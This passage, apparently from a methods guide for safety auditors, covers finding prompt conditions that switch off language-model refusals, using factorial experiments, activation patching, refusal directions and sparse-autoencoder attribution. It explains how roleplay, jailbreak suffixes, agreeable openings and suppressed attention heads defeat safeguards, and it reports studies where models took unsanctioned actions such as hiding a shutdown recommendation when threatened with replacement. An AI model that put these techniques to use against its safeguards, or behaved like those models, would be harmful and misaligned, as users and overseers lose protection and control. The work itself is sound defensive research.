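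Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so the order of testing mattered a great deal. With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise covering designs found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and starting with combinations on which other models had failed found about 80%. Covering designs did worst because they cover only pairs of settings, while many failures depended on four, the kind and strength of each of the two changes. Auditors looking for inhibitors could likewise start with combinations that worked on earlier models, although safety failures may carry over between models less well than failures on blurred images do.

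A covering design shows that a prompt fails but not which conditions are responsible, so the auditor still has to narrow down the cause by deleting conditions from the prompt.

### Twelve factors in one experiment

Another way to handle a large number of combinations is to sample them at random. Järviniemi and colleagues did this to study unsanctioned behaviour, or actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. Six of their twelve factors are strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how to achieve a goal.

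| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Someone plans to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Misbehaving would achieve its aim | Date of the scenario |
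| Its reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

For each sample, a program chose a value for every factor independently and built the scenario from them. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments, and 21% showed unsanctioned behaviour. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

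Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current value. The sum b + c₁ + … + c₁₂ is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds. If b is −3 and every c is zero, the rate is 4.7%. One factor that doubles the odds raises the rate to 9.1%, and two such factors raise it to 16.6%.

The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each number and narrows that range using the data. The starting range for b centres on −3, and the range for each c on zero, meaning no effect. The results are averages over the values that remain plausible, with 95% intervals. This approach is useful when failures are rare, because a model that never misbehaved in 300 samples gets a low estimated rate instead of an infinite odds ratio.

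Besides stated goals and goal conflicts, the factors with the largest effects were instructions not to do things people would disapprove of and instructions about acting independently. Where stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction in 92% of cases. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. However, the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs and mentioned the chances of success more subtly, so the models may have missed the information about success.

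To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's predictions. Let S be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and T the improvement from all twelve. The strategic share is

(S − N + T) / 2T

which averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add to the others. If S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30% and 70%.

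This near-equal split is weak evidence about models in general, because it depends on how forcefully the researchers worded each factor. A milder threat or a sterner warning could easily shift it. The split also depends on the environments. In one, the model's user asked it to send an email opposing a purchase, and some Claude models asked for clarification first, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned. When they left out this environment and three others where the behaviour could have an innocent explanation, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, and so did the strategic share.

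### What an additive model leaves out

The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are and, when environments are pooled, whatever the environment is. The email result shows how misleading this can be, since a goal conflict mattered far more there than elsewhere.

In the roleplay figures, when the persona is absent, the scenario multiplies the odds of harmful help by 1.5 without the closing instructions and by 5.4 with them. An additive regression fitted to those four rates misses this interaction and gives a single multiplier of about 3.4. A developer relying on it would overestimate the danger of the scenario alone and underestimate the danger of the scenario with the instructions.

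Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are plausible. They tested whether the chance of success mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was watching, or under certain instructions about reasoning, and found no significant interactions. They did not look further, partly because estimates of interactions are less certain and partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the factors' own effects. Ruan and colleagues' results on goals and pressure fit that expectation, but in the roleplay results the interaction was larger than the two separate effects combined.

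Another check suggests that the regression missed much of the conditions' effect. For a few models and environments, the researchers sampled the same configurations 30 times to estimate how much of the variation in behaviour the conditions could explain. Even a larger regression, with extra factors specific to each environment, captured only about half of that explainable variation on average. Interactions could account for some of the rest, but so could details that neither regression included, such as which transcripts a program had randomly chosen for the model to review. The researchers have published their data, so others could test the 66 possible pairs of factors directly.

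### Scenarios tuned until they fail

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of these environments, and they had to rewrite some environments substantially before they had anything to study. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which the way researchers select a scenario produces the effect they later measure.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether threats make a model misbehave. They draft scenarios that contain a threat and keep rewriting until the model misbehaves in one. Because of accidents of wording, the model misbehaves 40% of the time in one draft out of ten and never in the rest. The same is true with the threat removed, but whether a draft causes misbehaviour without the threat is independent of whether it does so with the threat. Averaged over all drafts, the model misbehaves 4% of the time with or without the threat, so threats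 have no overall effect. But the auditor stops at a draft where the rate is 40% with the threat, and when they delete the threat, the expected rate is only 4%.

Taking fresh samples wouldn't reveal the problem, because the draft really does fail more often with the threat. The comparison correctly identifies a cause of that particular failure, but it is a mistake to treat the drop in failures without the threat as evidence about threats in general. If the auditor had tuned the scenario without a threat and then added one, the same procedure would have made threats seem to prevent failures.

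As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change to an environment on random combinations of factors, using randomly chosen models. They tried to raise the average rate instead of tuning one combination that they expected to fail. They also preregistered their research questions and planned analysis, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

These precautions reduce the bias but don't remove it. The random combinations favoured conditions that the researchers expected to cause trouble. For instance, 75% contained a goal conflict and 89% a stated goal. Changes that worked only alongside a goal therefore had more influence on the final environments than changes that worked only without one. People also revised the environments to produce misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

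*SchemeArena* is more exposed to this problem. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when it contained both a long-term goal and a hint about pursuing that goal. They later removed the goal and the hint and found much less scheming. Selection probably explains part of that drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B and o1, which were not used in the selection, also schemed far more with the goal than without it.

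The roleplay study may have a milder version of the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues based their prompts on earlier jailbreaks, which people presumably shared because the whole prompt worked. Parts taken from such prompts will tend to look weak on their own, so their interaction will look larger than it would for parts chosen at random.

### Confirming a combination on new cases

The best protection against circular analysis is a held-out test. The auditor finds a combination using one set of requests and scenarios, fixes its wording, and then measures all four rates on cases not used in the search. The auditor studying threats would need new scenarios, not just new replies to the old one. They would be written without checking whether they produce failures, and each would be tested with and without the threat.

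A held-out test also reduces the number of comparisons to correct for. If none of the 780 pairs interacted, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 39 false findings. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair would be tested at the 0.0064% level. Detecting the 34-point roleplay interaction at that level would take about 140 replies to each of its four prompts instead of 47. If the auditor first narrows the list to five pairs and tests only those on new cases, the threshold is 1% and about 70 replies per prompt are enough.

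Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the p-value of the strongest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which examines how translating parts of a prompt into Chinese or Spanish affects refusals, used this correction. Only one of its eight interactions on refusal remained significant, and it was small, at 4.7 points.

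It is hard to keep test cases out of the search when a project lasts for months. In the later experiments of the roleplay study, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the model's internal states and reserved 258 pairs of requests for the final tests. Their records show that 230 of these pairs had already appeared in earlier analyses, which may have influenced what they chose to test. They therefore present the results as a repetition on a different set of requests, not as an independent confirmation.

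## Activation patching, or swapping internal states between two prompts

Experiments on the prompt can establish that an inhibitor lowers the refusal rate, but not what it changes inside the model. An auditor who can read and edit internal states can look for that change with activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the reply.

The auditor starts with two prompts that contain the same request. The model refuses one of them and, because of an added inhibitor, answers the other. The procedure has four steps:

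1. Run both prompts and store the internal states. These can be the residual stream or the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs.
2. Run the answered prompt again, but replace its state at one layer and position with the stored state from the refused prompt.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers and write its reply as usual.
4. Measure the refusal rate, then repeat the procedure at other layers and positions.

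Researchers usually express the result as a share of the original difference between the prompts:

effect = (patched rate − answered rate) / (refused rate − answered rate)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored refusal. In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of the time without the inhibitor, 20% with it, and 55% with it after a patch. The effect is (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost refusals. If each rate came from 100 replies, the standard error of this effect would be about 0.08. If the inhibitor had lowered refusals only from 25% to 20%, a chance difference of 2 points would have looked like an effect of 0.4. Patching therefore works best on inhibitors that greatly reduce refusals.

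Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues applied this formula to their pictures and questions that differ in one detail, and traced how the safety verdict forms. Patches had the most effect at the changed word or picture region in early layers, at the text that followed in middle layers, and at the final token, from which the model predicts its answer, in later layers. When a model detected a hazard but still classified the situation as safe, the hazard information was lost between the picture and the text after it. Strengthening that text's attention to the relevant parts of the picture corrected 32 of 59 such failures, while four other methods corrected at most 18.

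### Restoring refusal and removing it

The four steps test whether a state can restore refusal. An auditor can also copy a state from the answered prompt into the refused one and see whether refusal disappears. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), patches that restore a behaviour identify states sufficient for it, while those that break it identify necessary ones.

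These tests can identify different components. Suppose that two attention heads support refusal and the inhibitor switches both of them off. The results depend on how the model combines the heads:

| How refusal depends on the heads | Restoring one head in the answered prompt | Switching off one head in the refused prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The model refuses again | The model still refuses |
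| Both heads are needed | The model still answers | The model stops refusing |

If an auditor patches one head at a time, trying only to restore refusal will miss two heads that refusal needs together, and trying only to remove it will miss two heads if either is enough to produce it.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that patching a single position worked much better in one direction than in the other. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B, and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer for safety reasons. Copying the state at the last position from the answering run into the refusing run, at a late layer, made the model give the correct letter every time. The best reverse copy at that position produced no refusals. Half of the replies still began with the correct letter, the rate expected from guessing, so the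 copy may have erased the answer without producing a refusal. When the researchers copied the last three positions together from the refusing run, 84% of the replies were refusals.

A control experiment replaced the instruction to withhold the answer with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Copying the internal state at one position then switched the behaviour in both directions. This suggests that refusal is harder to restore than other instructed behaviour, although the difference may arise because a wrong letter is a simpler output than a refusal. The main experiment tests obedience to an instruction to refuse, which may work differently from a refusal learned in safety training. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on harmful requests, but describe that evidence as weaker.

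### The refusal direction

Copying a whole state also copies information about the prompt's topic and wording. A narrower test changes the state along only one direction, such as the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between the model's mean state on harmful prompts it refuses and its mean state on harmless prompts it answers.

To see why a difference in means picks out refusal, write the state for a refused prompt as m + r + e and the state for an answered prompt as m + e. Here m is what all the prompts have in common, r is what only the refused prompts have in common, and e is particular to each prompt. The difference in means is

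average refused state − average answered state = r + (average e of refused prompts) − (average e of answered prompts)

If e varies randomly around zero, its averages shrink as the number of prompts grows, and the result approaches r. With 128 prompts in each group, the random variation in an average is about one-eleventh of the variation between single prompts. But r includes anything that consistently separates the groups. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the direction will also contain that difference in topic.

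Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions at different layers and positions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Removing this direction from the models' states sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction barely changed most general abilities, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods.

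They also studied an inhibitor, a string of mostly meaningless text that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string greatly weakened the refusal direction at the last token, while random strings of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the string present they attended to the string instead. This is a plausible account of how added text can stop a refusal, but it comes from one string and one small model.

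Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of directions that all control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them still produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Some parts of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction.

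A clear difference in means also doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, Liu and colleagues found that most of the difference between answering and refusing states lay along one direction, yet adding or removing that direction had little effect. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because Arditi and colleagues edited much more of the computation and studied refusals of harmful requests. But an auditor who tracks only one direction could still miss an inhibitor that acts on another part of refusal.

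### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found harmfulness represented at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. It also found that some jailbreaks weakened refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

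Evidence from individual attention heads supports this separation. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared how heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B responded to harmful requests that the models refused and to jailbreak versions that they answered. The jailbreaks suppressed some heads, mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers continued to signal harm. Suppressing eight of the early heads on ordinary harmful requests raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95%, though Yin and colleagues note that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. The jailbreaks they studied were also unusual, since only about 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attempts succeeded on requests that the models otherwise refused.

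Supplying the start of the model's reply separates harmfulness from refusal even more clearly. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a detector on the model's states at the last token of the prompt, where it scored harmful requests near 1 and harmless ones near 0. A short agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100% to 3%, and the requests it now answered had an average harm score of 0.975. The opening could not have changed this score, because a transformer computes the states of earlier tokens without using later ones. Because the score was already high, a failure to represent the harm cannot explain why the model answered.

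A detector that reads only the prompt is therefore unaffected by supplied openings, but inhibitors in the prompt can still affect it. Its performance also depends on its training examples. Kwon's detector gave an average score of only 0.49 to harmful requests worded differently from those it was trained on.

Reading information from a state does not show that the model uses it. In the two-option task, a simple probe perfectly recovered the withheld answer from states that led to a refusal. Patching can test whether a harm signal affects the reply.

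### What roleplay changes

Chowdhury and colleagues combined both approaches in their roleplay study. They first measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the roleplay. Let r be the difference between the average states without roleplay, and d the same difference with roleplay. The strength of the signal is

(d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot is the product used for projection. A score of 1 means that the signal kept its full strength along the original direction, and 0 means that none of it remained. These are the ranges for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, averaged over late layers:

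| Result of the roleplay | Score at the request | Score where the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| The model still refused | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

Some of the gap between the two positions is unavoidable, because the closing instructions come after the request and cannot affect the states at the request. Llama and Qwen also received a short system message only when there was no roleplay, which may have contributed, but Gemma received none in either case and showed the same pattern. Comparing the two rows is more informative, since both groups of prompts contained roleplay. The signal where the reply begins was two to three times as strong when the model still refused.

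The researchers then edited the states where the reply begins. Adding back the missing part of the signal restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. Removing the signal from prompts without roleplay stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. They chose the settings for these results using the same requests they had used to compute the edits, so the figures probably overstate the typical effect.

A more careful test used separate requests and reversed the average change caused by one part of the roleplay. In prompts that also had the closing instructions, reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful help by 13 to 72 percentage points across four models. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made those two models more likely to refuse in general, so it cannot count as a selective repair of the safeguard.

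The researchers also traced the effect in Llama to particular attention heads. When they copied the outputs of three heads from a prompt without the scenario into the same prompt with it, harmful help fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Copying random groups of other heads had much less effect. The reverse copy raised harmful help by only 20.5 points. For the closing instructions, copying the outputs of three different heads lowered harmful help by 29.5 points, while the reverse copy raised it by only 1.2 points.

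Those results reverse the pattern in the two-option task, where refusal was easier to remove than to restore. One possible reason is that other components kept the safeguard working after the reverse copy. The outcomes also differ, because a reply counts as harmful help only if it gives real assistance. Copying a few heads may stop a refusal without producing that assistance. We can't assume that either direction is always easier.

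### Continuation against refusal

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a jailbreak that changes the position of a short phrase inviting the model to continue. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly refuse when the phrase is inside the user's message, but give harmful help much more often when it comes just after the message.

They looked for the responsible heads with path patching. In ordinary patching, a changed head can affect the reply through any later component. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route by holding other components at their original outputs. They scored each head with the formula

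score = D(refused, jailbreak) − D(refused, patched)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

The paper describes the patched run as the refused run with one head's output copied from the jailbreak, but a head that did nothing would then leave D(refused, patched) at zero and get the highest score. The formula makes sense if the researchers copied in the opposite direction, from the refused run into the jailbreak, though the paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

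Deng and colleagues' later experiments are better evidence because they changed the heads directly. Setting some of the high-scoring heads to zero increased harmful replies, so the researchers called these safety heads, and they called others continuation heads because zeroing them reduced harmful replies. On one benchmark, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 16% of jailbreak prompts. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4%, and doing so for three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

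This supports their view that a tendency to continue text competes with refusal, which is a version of the competing-objectives explanation. Kwon's work on supplied openings also supports this view. In a base model, which had no safety training, stopping the early part of the reply from attending to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary text prediction and not to need a special mechanism that disables safeguards.

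Deng and colleagues also tested whether the safety heads recognise harm or carry out refusals. They added a question that required the model to accept if a request was harmful and refuse if it was harmless. Setting the heads to zero lowered Llama-2's detection of harmful requests from 89% to 51.5%, which suggests that they help it recognise harm. In Qwen, setting the heads to zero made no difference, but multiplying their outputs by five lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%, which suggests that these heads push the model towards refusing even when refusal is the wrong answer. Heads that patching identifies as important may therefore have different functions in different models.

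Both this study and the roleplay study trace a large change in behaviour to a few heads, but the roleplay evidence is stronger. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their main patches on a separate set of requests and judged replies of up to 256 tokens. Deng and colleagues used replies of only 32 tokens, which may be too short to show whether a model goes on to give real help or reverses its initial response.

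### Common problems with patching

#### Prompts of different lengths

Patching is simplest when the prompts have the same number of tokens, because each position in one then has a counterpart in the other. An inhibitor usually adds text, which breaks this match. Auditors can either replace the inhibitor with neutral text that has the same number of tokens or patch only a part that both prompts share. Chowdhury and colleagues matched the three to seven tokens that introduce the reply, which are the same in every version of a prompt.

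Patching only those tokens could miss changes elsewhere. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the model constructs refusal most actively at an earlier token, the one just after what the paper calls the semantic anchor of the request. An auditor should patch several token positions before concluding that a layer doesn't matter.

#### States the model would never produce

A patch can combine states that never occur together in normal use, and the model may refuse only because the patch has disrupted its reply. After supplying an agreeable opening, Kwon replaced the state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful prompts, and the refusal rate returned to 100%. The average state from harmless prompts had exactly the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the harm signal restores refusal.

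A narrower edit gave a more believable result. Adding only the harm direction across the reply restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. But some random directions restored as much as 60%, so using only one as a control could have been very misleading. When Kwon recomputed the harm direction from separate prompts, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Setting a component to zero carries the same risk. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, warns that zeroing always creates an unnatural state. Copying a state from a real prompt is usually safer but still needs controls, such as copying states from harmless prompts, using random directions or heads, and checking that the model still answers harmless requests sensibly.

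#### Backup components

If several components can each support refusal, patching them one at a time may show no effect. Chowdhury and colleagues found a partial overlap between components. In one set of 32 requests, patching an MLP reduced harmful help by 40.6 percentage points, and patching three attention heads reduced it by 34.4. Patching both reduced it by 53.1 points, less than the 75 expected if the effects added up.

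Patching a single component can also fail because refusal depends on many components at once. In the two-option task, Liu and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by copying the whole residual stream at three positions. Copying a single head, the attention output alone or the MLP output alone at the same layer and positions had no effect in either direction. An auditor who tried only these smaller patches would have wrongly ruled out that layer.

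#### Judging by the first token

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Patching each one separately on 100 prompts takes more than 100,000 runs, so researchers often measure only the probability of the next token instead of generating full replies. This works well if a few tokens account for nearly all the probability. In the study of pictures and safety questions, "Yes" and "No" together accounted for at least 99.7% of the probability in the three main models. In another model, Muse Glimmer, they accounted for only 42%, so comparing those two words left out most of what the model might say.

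Even an accurate measure of the next token can fail to reflect the rest of the reply. Liu and colleagues added the average difference between refusing and answering states to Qwen2.5-7B at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.5, correct answers fell from 100% to zero, but refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. A first-token measure based on the correct letter would have scored the weaker edit as a complete success. Auditors can use the next token to narrow down the candidates, then generate full replies for the few that seem to matter.

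### Using the results to choose new prompts

Auditors can use patching to explain a condition only after someone has found it, because they need a prompt that makes the safeguard fail to have a second run to copy internal states from. Even a complete explanation of how one roleplay prompt works doesn't guarantee that other conditions work the same way.

An auditor can still use the results to choose which prompts to try next. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the three heads affected by the scenario responded to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. They wrote prompts that differed only in whether the instruction was to carry out the activity or analyse it, and copied the heads' outputs between them. Copying from the "carry out" version into the "analyse" version reduced harmful help by 44 to 59 points. However, copying between different wordings of the "analyse"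 instruction also changed the results, so the heads' role remains unclear. An auditor could follow this up without patching by testing many wordings of both instructions on new requests.

The attention results suggest another experiment, in which the auditor repeats the request after the inhibitor. If the inhibitor works by drawing attention away from the request, this may bring the refusal back. If the refusal returns, the auditor can look for other long or prominent passages that separate a request from the start of the reply, such as a detailed output format.

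Internal measurements can also help auditors choose which of many ordinary contexts to test. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 system prompts and one harmful request. Sampling 30 replies with each prompt would take 300,000 replies. Measuring the refusal signal where the reply begins takes one pass through each prompt and no generated text. The auditor could then sample 6,000 replies from the 200 prompts with the weakest signal, and also sample replies from another 200 prompts chosen at random. If the random group also contains many failures, the measurement is missing some of the ways a context can stop a refusal.

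Narrower patches may give more specific ideas about what switches off refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) changes one concept at one token at a time until the model refuses again, which can point to particular words in the prompt. The auditor can then edit those words and count the refusals.

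## Feature attribution, or scoring what reduced refusal

Patching measures the effect of one change inside the model, but each change needs its own run. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama-3.1-8B can describe each of the model's 32 layers with 32,768 features. That makes about a million features, and over 50 million possible patches for a 50-token prompt. Attribution estimates the effects of all these patches at once. As Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, it takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how strongly each number inside the model affects a chosen output.

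### How the estimate works

The auditor starts with a prompt that the model refuses and a version that it answers because of an added inhibitor. They also need a refusal score R, such as the log-odds that the reply begins with a refusal. For each feature,

attribution = gradient × (value with the inhibitor − value without it)

The gradient is the rate at which R rises as the feature rises. In this invented example, the inhibitor lowers R from 2 to −1, so the probability of refusal falls from 88% to 27%:

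| Feature | Without inhibitor | With inhibitor | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Declining to help | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Fixed answer format | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Giving a warning | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

A negative attribution means that the change in the feature lowered refusal. The largest one here, for a drop in "declining to help", isn't very informative because it nearly restates the result. "Fixed answer format" is a better lead. It appears only with the inhibitor and lowers refusal, so the words that activate it are a candidate inhibitor. If those words are "reply with a table and nothing else", the auditor can delete that sentence and count the refusals.

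The estimate treats R as linear, which can be badly wrong. Suppose R rises one for one with a feature until the feature reaches 2, then stays flat. If the inhibitor lowers the feature from 4 to 0, R falls by 2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, which gives an attribution of 0, and the gradient at 0 is one, which gives −4. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient at many points between the two values. Here the average is 0.5, which gives the correct attribution of −2, but each extra point needs another backward pass.

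### Tokens, attention heads and the refusal direction

To score a token, the auditor takes the change in the whole vector at that token's position in an early layer and computes its dot product with the gradient. An inhibitor's tokens have no counterpart in the original prompt, so the comparison prompt needs neutral text of the same length in their place.

Attention heads allow a simpler calculation. Because the residual stream is a running total, a state's projection onto the refusal direction is exactly the sum of the projections of everything added to it. An auditor can therefore see which heads contributed less to refusal when the inhibitor was present. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution can be split further:

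contribution of a token = attention to the token × projection of what the head copies from it

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a harmful request, and full attention would add 5 to the projection. The request then contributes 3. If an inhibitor cuts that attention to 10%, the request contributes only 0.5.

These sums count only direct contributions, so a head would score zero if it only passed information about harm to a later head that then wrote to the refusal direction.

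Another reason gradients can miss important heads is that they describe only small changes. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked for heads that make models comply with jailbreaks. Halving or doubling the output of selected heads had weak and inconsistent effects, but removing the heads clearly reduced compliance. A gradient would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing those heads.

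The projection also depends on where the auditor measures it. *HARC* (2026) tracked a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction under three jailbreaks. While the model read the prompt, a persona jailbreak weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and a jailbreak that put the request into code weakened both. Automated rewriting suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal was active, so an auditor who measured only the refusal direction could have wrongly expected a refusal. Under both the persona and rewriting jailbreaks, the two signals returned strongly during the reply, but too late to change its course.

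Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, followed the projection from the prompt into the reply. They compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using

projection at token t = average over layers of (state at t · refusal vector)

On harmful requests, the reasoning models' projections stayed fairly close to the chat models' during the prompt, then dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. Forcing the reply to begin with the word "Safety" cut unsafe answers from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter one.

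That is good evidence that the first token matters, but the size of the drop did not reliably indicate how often a model failed. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model and only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one, which was less safe. Some of the drop may also reflect word choice, since the reasoning models nearly always opened with something like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

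### Scoring features from a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely have a clear meaning. An SAE rewrites the vector h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the f's at zero. A feature's attribution is the gradient along its direction multiplied by the change in its activity. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it most.

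Yeo and colleagues found that attribution alone worked poorly for refusal. It scores the probability of a single first word, so it often picked features that had little to do with refusing. So they kept only features close to the refusal direction, ranked those by attribution, and tested the highest-ranked ones by suppressing them and judging whole replies.

They did this for seven categories of harmful request. Features that appeared in every category had the most control over refusal, while the category-specific ones seemed to represent the harm itself. Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing a hundred times as many randomly chosen features cut it by 5% and 19%. So recognising harm seems to contribute to refusal.

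They then took harmful requests in disguised wording and compared each with a plainly worded version that the model refused. These are the falls in feature activity caused by the disguise:

| | Refusal features, Gemma | Harm features, Gemma | Refusal features, Llama | Harm features, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model complied | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| The model still refused | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

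In Llama, successful disguises weakened the refusal features but barely affected the harm features, so the model seems to have recognised the harm and then failed to refuse. In Gemma they weakened both, so the same kind of jailbreak may work differently in the two models. The comparison covers a minority of cases, because the models refused only 38% and 42% of the undisguised requests.

Yeo and colleagues also added jailbreak suffixes to requests one token at a time and measured the refusal features after each. In one example on Gemma, the features fell sharply at the word "fictional". This method takes little compute and can find the part of a long context worth testing, but a word's score depends on everything before it. If two words each suffice to suppress the features, the method attributes the whole drop to the earlier one.

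### LOCA: restoring refusal one feature at a time

Those feature sets describe refusal in general. An auditor with one failing prompt wants to know why that prompt worked, and LOCA is a method for this. Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja introduced it in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. It takes a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, and looks for the fewest feature changes that bring the refusal back:

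1. Match the tokens. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request until it is as long as the jailbreak. The fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply match one to one.
2. Rank the changes. For every SAE feature at every token in a chosen layer, estimate how far moving the feature to its value in the refused prompt would shift the model's first word towards the refusal.
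3. Make the best change. Patch that feature at that token and leave the rest of the vector alone.
4. Run the remaining layers, recompute all the gradients, and repeat.

The score in step 2 is

(gradient of D · v) × ((h refused − h jailbreak) · v)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first-word probabilities for the two prompts. D measures distance from the refusal, so here the most negative score marks the change most likely to restore it.

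In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned after 6 to 8 changes on average. In layers where LOCA worked well, it took about 9 changes in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. They averaged gradients over all the tokens and ranked the features only once. LOCA scores each token separately and recomputes after each change, and it did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed these two steps.

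They checked the gradient estimates against the real effects of 28,000 patches in Llama. The correlation was 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested, which has the most computation after it. This result is reassuring about the changes that LOCA tries, but the check can't detect a feature that the gradient wrongly scored near zero and LOCA never patched.

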